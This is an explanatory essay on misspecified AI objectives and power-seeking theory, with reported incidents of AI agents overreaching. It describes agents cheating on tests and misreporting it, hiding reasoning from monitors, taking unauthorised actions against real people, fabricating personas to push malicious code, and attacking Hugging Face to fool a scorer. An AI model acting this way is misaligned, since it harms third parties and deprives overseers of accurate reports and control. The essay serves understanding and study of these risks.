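As $x$ rises from 10 to 50, the machine makes people better off, and an inspector who visited at 20, 30 and 40 would find an improvement every time. Each unit moved to hamburgers changes the true value by about $1/x-1/y$, which turns negative once $x$ passes 50. The machine's own score keeps rising by the same amount with each unit, even as the true value falls without limit when $x$ approaches 100.

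This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of hamburgers may be a decent measure of how well people eat as long as nobody tries to maximise it.

The amount of harm depends on the formula for true value. If it were $x+y$, every split would be worth 100 and the machine would do no harm, because extra hamburgers would fully make up for the lost cows. With square roots instead of logarithms, the value would be 12.6 at the start, 14.1 at the even split and 10 when only hamburgers remained, which is worse than the start but still a limited loss. The loss can be unlimited only if the machine uses up something people can't do without. Air and the people themselves clearly fit that description, but cows less clearly do.

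### When an incomplete objective has to fail

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare objectives to contracts. A complete contract would set out what happens in every possible state of the world, but real contracts don't, partly because some states can't be observed or can't be proved in court. They argue that people who write reward functions for AI systems also leave things out, unintentionally and unavoidably.

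In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission leads to disaster. Their world has $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or, if nothing limits it, grows forever.

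Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower an ignored attribute slightly, use what this frees up to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final. The cows disappear for the same reason. They point out that this doesn't yet show that the final state is bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

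The second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. Let $U$ be the person's true utility, and consider all the states that are possible and at least as good as some level $u$:

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0,\ U(s)\ge u\}.$$

If this set is compact (closed and limited in extent) for every $u$, then optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to any level, however low, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some $u$, this outcome isn't guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy. Roughly, compactness means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The hamburger example meets this condition if each attribute is the logarithm of the land it gets. The version with $x+y$ doesn't, because more hamburgers can always make up for a further loss of everything else.

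Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. True utility also ends in a loss for every other pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

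The theorem is sound, but its conditions are demanding. The robot has to keep pursuing the same proxy for as long as it takes, and the theorem doesn't specify how long that is. A machine too weak to get beyond $x=50$ only does good. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes made a similar exception for genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The guarantee also fails if the robot can't change the ignored attributes, or if people replace the proxy in time.

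The proxy must also leave something out entirely. Suppose the hamburger machine maximises $\ln x+w\ln y$, so everything else counts, but at only a fraction $w$ of its proper weight. It then chooses $x=100/(1+w)$. If $w$ is one hundredth, $x$ is about 99 and the true value is about 4.6, which is dreadful, but the loss is finite. If $w$ is one ninth, $x$ is 90 and people are no worse off than at the start. An objective that includes everything can therefore get the weights badly wrong and still avoid ruin, at least when it has the right shape. If the machine maximised $x+wy$ instead, any $w$ below 1 would make it turn everything into hamburgers.

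### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information about people's preferences an objective needs before a very capable machine can safely maximise it. They study objectives that score only the outcome, not how the machine brings it about. In their model, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network is safe because it is too incompetent to do more than fall over, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective would rearrange the world into something nobody could live in.

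They count a result as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between what these two robots achieve. To stay above it, an objective $\hat r$ must carry at least this many bits of information about the true preferences $r^*$:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,D\!\left(V^\dagger\,\|\,q\right).$$

Here $p$ is the best chance that a capable machine could bring about any one outcome named in advance, $q$ is a small number that reflects how well a random objective does, and $D$ measures how different two biased coins are when one lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $q$. If we use invented figures of 0.5 for $V^\dagger$, 0.001 for $q$ and one in a million for $p$, then $D$ is about 4 bits and the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far more in practice. For a program that maintains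 a company's software, one outcome is a complete record of everything that happens afterwards, which might take terabytes to describe. The objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the program could not achieve the first choices.

The main result assumes that knowing people's preferences about one outcome doesn't help predict their preferences about any other. Learning that people would hate to lose the cows in Wales would then be no guide to how they feel about the cows in France. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that this hardly helps, but they still treat the groups as independent. Real preferences follow patterns, so a short instruction can convey a lot to a model that has already learned those patterns. The bound also counts information from any source, and pretraining on human writing supplies a great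 deal. The result is therefore a strong argument against listing acceptable outcomes one by one, but a weak one against objectives that use concepts a model already has.

### Goals that help with other goals

The hamburger machine has an obvious use for cows, but the worry also covers machines that don't, such as one built to prove theorems or make paperclips. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. An *instrumental goal* is one pursued only because it helps to reach another goal. It is *convergent* if it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

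*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the things usually suggested as useful to a machine, almost whatever its goal. A machine can't make paperclips if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to survive. It also has a reason to stop anyone changing its goal, because that would probably mean fewer paperclips. Money, energy, information, computing power and greater intelligence would help too. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, and turns the planet and everybody on it into computers to do so. Such a machine could use the land cows stand on for solar panels, even though cows are a poor source of computer parts.

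Most of these goals are forms of power, in the sense of being able to influence what happens. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The power of a state $s$ is

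$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards if the reward function were $R$. The average runs over many possible reward functions. The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent no longer has any control over that.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With $n$ such states, all one step away, its power is $n/(n+1)$.

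They then prove that under certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for "most" reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the states are given rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible arrangements. With a thousand possible final states, each with a different reward, shutdown would be best in one arrangement out of a thousand. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time therefore tends to avoid being shut down. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

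Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for perfect policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They did not prove that such agents would take over the world. They conjecture that agents which care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power takes power away from anyone else. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned policies.

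In one of their examples, a robot is crossing a room that contains a vase. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves the robot with fewer options. A cow is also much easier to take apart than to put back together, so a machine with no immediate use for cows might do best to leave them alone for now. This reasoning wouldn't protect cows from the hamburger machine, which has an immediate use for them.

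### What the critics say

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes claims that people tend to conflate. Power may be useful for many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, and still less that they will pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

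This is right, but the hamburger machine has none of those other values. The bank example shows that "machines will seize power" doesn't follow from "power is useful" without a premise about what the machines value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem has such a premise, since it starts from an objective that leaves something out. Thorstad would reply that developers are unlikely to build machines with values that bad, which is a claim about training, not about the usefulness of power.

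He also objects to using claims about "most reward functions" to predict what an actual machine will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never likely to end up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. This is a convincing objection to predicting a machine's behaviour by counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage seeking power.

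Thorstad's other main objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless internal states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers have an easy way to retire dangerous machines, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict its behaviour. The example damages the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the simpler reason for avoiding shutdown, that an agent with a particular goal usually can't pursue it while switched off. The hamburger machine would stay out of Dreamland, however large it was, because there are no hamburgers there.

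The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent, but doesn't think power is one of them. He agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that taking power from people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also warns that some definitions of "power" make it trivial to claim that power is a convergent goal. If the word just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, everyone has a use for it.

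Tarsney offers a partial defence. He describes a position by all the *lotteries* an agent could bring about from it, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that a second does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first and will run some risk to reach it. For example, if the first position is worth 0.7 to the agent, its present position 0.6 and failure 0, the agent will try for the first position as long as the chance of failure is below one in seven.

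Real choices rarely look like this, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. When neither set of options contains the other, Tarsney can compare them only by treating outcomes as interchangeable, which gives a much weaker result. An agent with random goals is then at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, but not necessarily more likely. He concludes that the claim about power has some truth but often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, presumably because an agent that can bring about almost anything has given up almost nothing. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting what a machine that runs one restaurant would do, and more useful for a machine that could control the world's farmland.

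### Would an indifferent machine kill everyone?

Even people who expect machines to take over disagree about what would happen next. Those who think an indifferent machine would destroy all life on Earth first point to energy. According to one rough estimate, burning the living matter on a square metre of ground releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. An indifferent machine would take that energy if collecting it used less than it yielded, even though sunlight would supply as much within two weeks. The machine might also build collectors around the sun, in which case the Earth would freeze even if the machine left the cows alone. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so the machine might kill them because that may take less effort than watching them forever.

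An obvious objection is that people are much more powerful than cows and haven't wiped them out. The usual answer is that farmers keep cows because nobody can yet turn the material in a cow into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and those that remain survive largely because some people like horses.

Others think survival is much more likely than this suggests. A machine might keep people alive for trade or research, or in case some other powerful being would react badly to their destruction. Several machines might hold one another in check. The technology for rearranging matter so efficiently may be impossible, or the first machine to try to kill everyone may be too weak to succeed. One participant in the dispute estimated that a hostile AI takeover would have about a 40% chance of killing most people and about a 20% chance of killing more than 99%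 of them. He still regarded such a takeover as terrible.

Much of the disagreement is about the difference between not caring about people at all and caring very little. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light. A machine that controlled the whole solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight, so even very slight concern for people might be enough. With no concern at all, it would have no reason to give up even that much. A system that has learned from human writing seems unlikely to end up with exactly zero concern. But people care about cows to some extent and still slaughter them. Slight concern wouldn't protect people while the machine was still fighting for control, when sparing them could mean giving up far more. It might also be concern for something only loosely related to what people want for themselves.

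### Just one hamburger

A goal-driven machine could still go to extremes if we asked it for only one hamburger. Suppose it scores 1 if there is a hamburger on the table at six o'clock and 0 if there isn't. It would then maximise the *probability* of that hamburger, as the broom did with its full cauldron. Even with the hamburger on the table, the camera might be faulty, or somebody might eat the hamburger at five to six. The machine could raise the probability further by making a second hamburger, locking the kitchen door, posting a guard outside, clearing the street and keeping a herd of cattle in reserve.

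Suppose there is a 1% chance of failure after the first hamburger, and every further precaution halves it. The $n$th precaution then adds $0.01/2^n$ to the probability of success. This gain is never zero, so if precautions are free, the machine never has a reason to stop before the deadline. If each one costs $c$, in the same units as the score, the machine stops as soon as

$$\frac{0.01}{2^n}<c.$$

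If each precaution carries a penalty of one ten-thousandth, the machine takes six. It takes 23 if the penalty is one billionth, and 33 if it is one trillionth. So the machine guards endlessly only if effort carries no penalty, or one so small that it hardly counts. Rounding has a similar effect, because a probability of success stored to about sixteen digits rounds to 1 after around fifty precautions.

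That makes the problem of the single hamburger much less inevitable than it sounds, but the penalty has to measure the right thing. If it measures electricity, it is another proxy, and the machine has no reason to avoid precautions that use very little, such as emailing a bomb threat to clear the street. The gains from further precautions may also not shrink smoothly. If success is worth 1, a drastic step that cuts the risk of failure from 1% to one in a million is worth almost 0.01, and a penalty of 0.0001 won't deter the machine.

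Another approach is to have the machine accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It then has no reason to prefer or reject a drastic plan, so its choice depends on which plans it considers first. If it begins with the ways people usually make hamburgers, it will probably fry some mince and stop.

### Do language models maximise anything?

Language models start from how people usually do things. A model that imitates human cooks buys mince because cooks buy mince, without comparing this with every other use of the world's cattle. Marklund and colleagues distinguish imitation training, which scores the actions themselves, from training that scores only results. Their theorem about catastrophe applies to the second kind.

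Developers often use both, first pretraining a model and then rewarding it for finished tasks. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit. The agent raises the limits to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This earns it a high reward but leaves the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

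How far such an agent moves from human habits depends partly on how hard its training pushes it. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its pretrained version while they train it on rewards. If $P_0(\pi)$ is the probability that the original model would choose plan $\pi$, $\hat r(\pi)$ the plan's expected reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the push, the ideal result of this training is

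$$P_\lambda(\pi)\propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat r(\pi)}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the original model chooses an ordinary plan with a reward of 0.9 almost every time, and a monstrous plan with a reward of 1 once in a billion times. At $\lambda=50$, the trained model chooses the monstrous plan about once in seven million times. The two plans become equally likely at about $\lambda=207$, and at $\lambda=300$ the monstrous plan is about ten thousand times as likely as the ordinary one. As with the Outcome Pump, unusual plans become the likely choice only when the pressure towards a high score is strong enough.

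Marklund and colleagues prove that moderate optimisation can be useful. For any limit on how much information an objective carries about people's preferences, some objective within that limit will do better than uninformed behaviour if it is optimised weakly enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. In the hamburger example, it corresponds to stopping somewhere around $x=50$. The theorem shows only that a suitable objective and strength of optimisation exist, and developers still have to find them.

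The arguments about power also tend to assume that an agent maximises expected utility, as Tarsney does in his proofs. Some researchers argue that any highly trained agent will come to behave this way, because others could exploit any inconsistencies in its behaviour and training would remove those inconsistencies. Tarsney is sceptical. He notes that language models aren't particularly goal-directed on their own, but that developers can build them into agents that plan how to reach a given objective and carry out the plan.

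Thorstad argues that language models are also much less likely to misread an objective. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It said it would not, because the purpose of a cure is to save lives and relieve suffering. The model had supplied a limit that the goal left out, which the hamburger machine could not do. But GPT-4o was only describing what it would do, and the experiment with insecure code showed that a little further training can override its good sense.

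The classical argument therefore fits some language models better than others. One alignment researcher finds the optimistic view plausible for systems that learn by imitation and from ratings of their individual actions, as early versions of ChatGPT mostly did, but not for agents that can discover a lot of useful new information on their own and act on it. Such an agent can come up with plans that no human ever wrote down, and if its training rewards only the result, the reward doesn't distinguish plans people would accept from plans they would hate.

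## Do current AI agents overreach in practice?

An agent overreaches when it takes actions, resources or access beyond what the person who set the task would have accepted. In July 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a way to measure this in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. The coefficient would measure how far an agent's behavior departs from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They point out that a friend who goes to get you a coffee won't snatch one from a stranger, even though you never told them not to.

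An agent can overreach by misunderstanding the request, such as by changing your phone number when you only wanted fewer spam calls. It can also overreach by getting you exactly what you wanted in a way that harms everyone else, such as by posing as millions of buyers to improve your chances of getting a concert ticket. Simply failing at the task or being tricked by a third party doesn't count as overreach.

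The essay describes a way to test agents for overreach. Researchers would give agents tasks in a sealed copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody can complete honestly. They would run the same model in several *harnesses*, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and controls how freely it can act, to see which limits prevent overreach. They would also mark down an agent that avoids overreach by refusing to work or asking endless questions.

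Schneier and Raghavan want to weight each failure by the harm it would cause, which can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose one agent does something mildly annoying, with a harm of 1, in 10% of its tasks, and another deletes a company's records, with a harm of 1,000, in 0.1% of its tasks. The first does an average of 0.1 units of harm per task and the second does 1, so the second is ten times worse even though it fails a hundred times less often. Most of the figures that developers and testers publish are unweighted failure rates.

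Raghavan and Schneier (2026) describe real cases in *AIs as Modern Genies*. In April, an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They argue that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context that makes a request sensible. The gym case doesn't support this very well, because a model that can predict what Americans think of laughing at a job interview can surely predict how people feel about losing their place in a class. The agent may have predicted this and cancelled the reservations anyway, or it may never have made the prediction.

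### Cheating on tests

Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks despite being told not to. Anthropic has since repeated the test with later models, both with and without an instruction not to cheat. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's results, and the website All Things How.

| Model | Cheated with no such instruction | Cheated when told not to |
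|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The instruction cut Opus 4.7's rate by almost three quarters, so much of its cheating may come from uncertainty about whether the user cares how the tests get passed. That uncertainty doesn't explain why it still cheated in one case in eight after being given the instruction. Instructions don't always help. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its windows and menus, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of cases without the instruction and 31.6% with it, while Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

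Every rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would be the case if Anthropic had made only 40 attempts with each model. With so few attempts, chance would typically move the larger figures by seven or eight points. The difference between 45% and 37.5% could then be due to chance, but the drop from 45% to 12.5% would be hard to explain that way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties compared with earlier models, but this finding is not a rate.

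Cheating also makes it harder to tell what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than it had caught any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

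METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

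METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as attempted cheating when a model takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to achieve its task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests did this at least occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned models afterwards, they often failed to admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

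METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside AI companies, gives a higher figure. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, as reported in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Because this is a share of successful runs, it can rise without any change in how willing a model is to cheat. Suppose an agent cheats its way through 2 tasks in 100. If it honestly completes another 90, about 2% of its successes involve cheating. If the tasks are harder and it honestly completes only 10, the share is about 17%.

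METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The incidents involve many different models, but the list can't show how often they happen, because nobody has counted the tasks that went smoothly.

### Real people in a simulated test

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills. Its security team then noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

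Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

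AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explicitly state how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within its scope. This mistake doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs had all the instructions they needed and behaved the same way. AISI can't be sure when the agents realised that the people they were contacting were real.

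On the day AISI published its report, another testing organisation disclosed further cases involving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A few days earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

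AISI later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, again with the developer's filters off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, tampering with software that others rely on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

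OpenAI's own test had almost the opposite result, with Sol going beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never doing so. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites these figures and criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the less flattering findings from outside testers. In another set of simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra pursued unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 runs, compared with 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration, according to the software company MindStudio. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks.

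Some critics suspect that OpenAI trained Astra out of particular kinds of misconduct without removing the cause, which would explain how the same model can score 0% in one test and 29.2% in another. But AISI counted only *completed* attacks, and Astra is a far better hacker than Sol. If, hypothetically, both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra had nearly always succeeded but Sol only one time in five, AISI would have got roughly the same results. So the increase doesn't prove that Astra is more willing to overreach, although 29.2% is a bad result however skilled the model is.

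MindStudio reports that Astra wrote less about what it was doing when researchers told it that another AI was monitoring its written reasoning, and that some of its successful attack attempts came with no written reasoning. A low rate of visible misconduct is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for a model that always writes down what it is doing.

### The attack on Hugging Face

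The most serious incident so far also began in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others running an unreleased and unusually persistent research model. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products so it could measure what the models could do without them.

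Agents had been finding ways around such limits since May. OpenAI describes a training run in which an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in a shared software store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and the store gradually became a message board. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the store so badly that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

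A day later, agents found a new way to leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 700 of the agents who used the board then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of its production systems and downloaded private code.

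By then the agents could already produce the correct flag for every task, having worked out how within hours of setting up the board. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer, falsify the record or replace their target with an easier one. Some looked for records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked, and the attack grew out of this search.

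As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat. The flags the agents already had would have earned full marks.

OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. But the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their own tasks had no solution. Their version is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. Either way, the agents wanted a passing score, and there is no sign that they had anything against Hugging Face.

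Wijk and colleagues found from transcripts published in August that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the board's research and because they were inclined to help their peers. This makes it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) July report that the models may not have considered it cheating, which quoted a Hugging Face engineer's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. One agent that came across the attack judged it to be malicious and refused to help.

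Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others something, so they weren't simply maximising their own scores. OpenAI thinks this cooperation carried over from training in which models did better by using an official tool to work together. If so, a habit that OpenAI wanted did a lot of damage in another setting.

Impossible tasks explain much of the rest. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the investigators believe that some of them can't be solved in the required way. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

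OpenAI then looked through its training records and found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site showing a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent probed its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded it for completing the task. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing its responses to different inputs. It found a way to copy the original instead, and training rewarded that too. As training went on, agents cheated and probed their surroundings in this way more often.

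The investigation has limits. OpenAI set the dates covered and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove confidential material from the published version, though the investigators say they marked every cut that was important to their conclusions. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They could not run the main model themselves. They did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, so that part of the story depends on OpenAI's account.

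### Misunderstanding, cheating or blundering?

Few of these cases look like a machine that misunderstood what people wanted. The best candidate is a much milder case from a customer-service test, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the letter of a company's rule against changing something but found an indirect way to make the change for the customer. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped doing this once the rule made clear that it covered every route to a change. The original wording was therefore probably a large part of the problem. Anthropic was rather pleased with the model's ingenuity, but acknowledged that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

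In the Hugging Face attack and much of the cheating on coding tests, the agents seem to have chased a score while knowing they shouldn't. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects cases in which agents reason openly about fooling the grader, and sometimes mention an instruction not to do so just before they ignore it. It also cites Kunvar Thaman, who found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes but thought that models often describe the trick in their reasoning as legitimate problem-solving. That may be why the models AISI tested called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

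"Chasing a score" could mean that an agent wants the score, or only that it has habits that earned high scores in training. The ExploitGym agents planned around the scorer in detail, so the first meaning fits their reasoning well. An agent that goes straight to the hidden answer without comment may just be repeating what worked before. The difference matters for predicting behavior, because an agent that wants the score will look for new ways to get it when its old habits stop working.

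The agents also collected other people's login details, obtained administrator rights and used computing power that someone else had rented. This is a small-scale example of the resource gathering that the theory of instrumental goals predicts, since access helps with almost any task. In the published accounts, the agents used what they gathered to pursue their test scores. There is no evidence that they wanted power for later, though nobody has established what they would have done with more time.

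*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) had already tested the hypothesis that models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, are more prone to instrumental goals than models trained on human feedback. In one example, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Written scenarios like these show that a model can come up with the idea, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent with real tools would act on it. OpenAI's finding that probing increased during training is stronger evidence, because it comes from the training of a model that later did the same probing in a real network.

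Plain error is the likeliest explanation for the deleted database, since losing the backups served no purpose that anybody has suggested. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) argues that many failures of advanced models are like this. It splits a model's average squared error over repeated attempts at the same task into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average attempt is from the right answer, and *variance* is how widely the attempts scatter around their average. A model's incoherence is then

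$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

Suppose an agent should order 10 kilograms of mince. If it orders 12 every time, its squared error is 4, all of it from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it orders 8 half the time and 12 the other half, its squared error is also 4, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. The first agent behaves as if it had a slightly different goal, and the second as if it had no settled goal. The researchers found that failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

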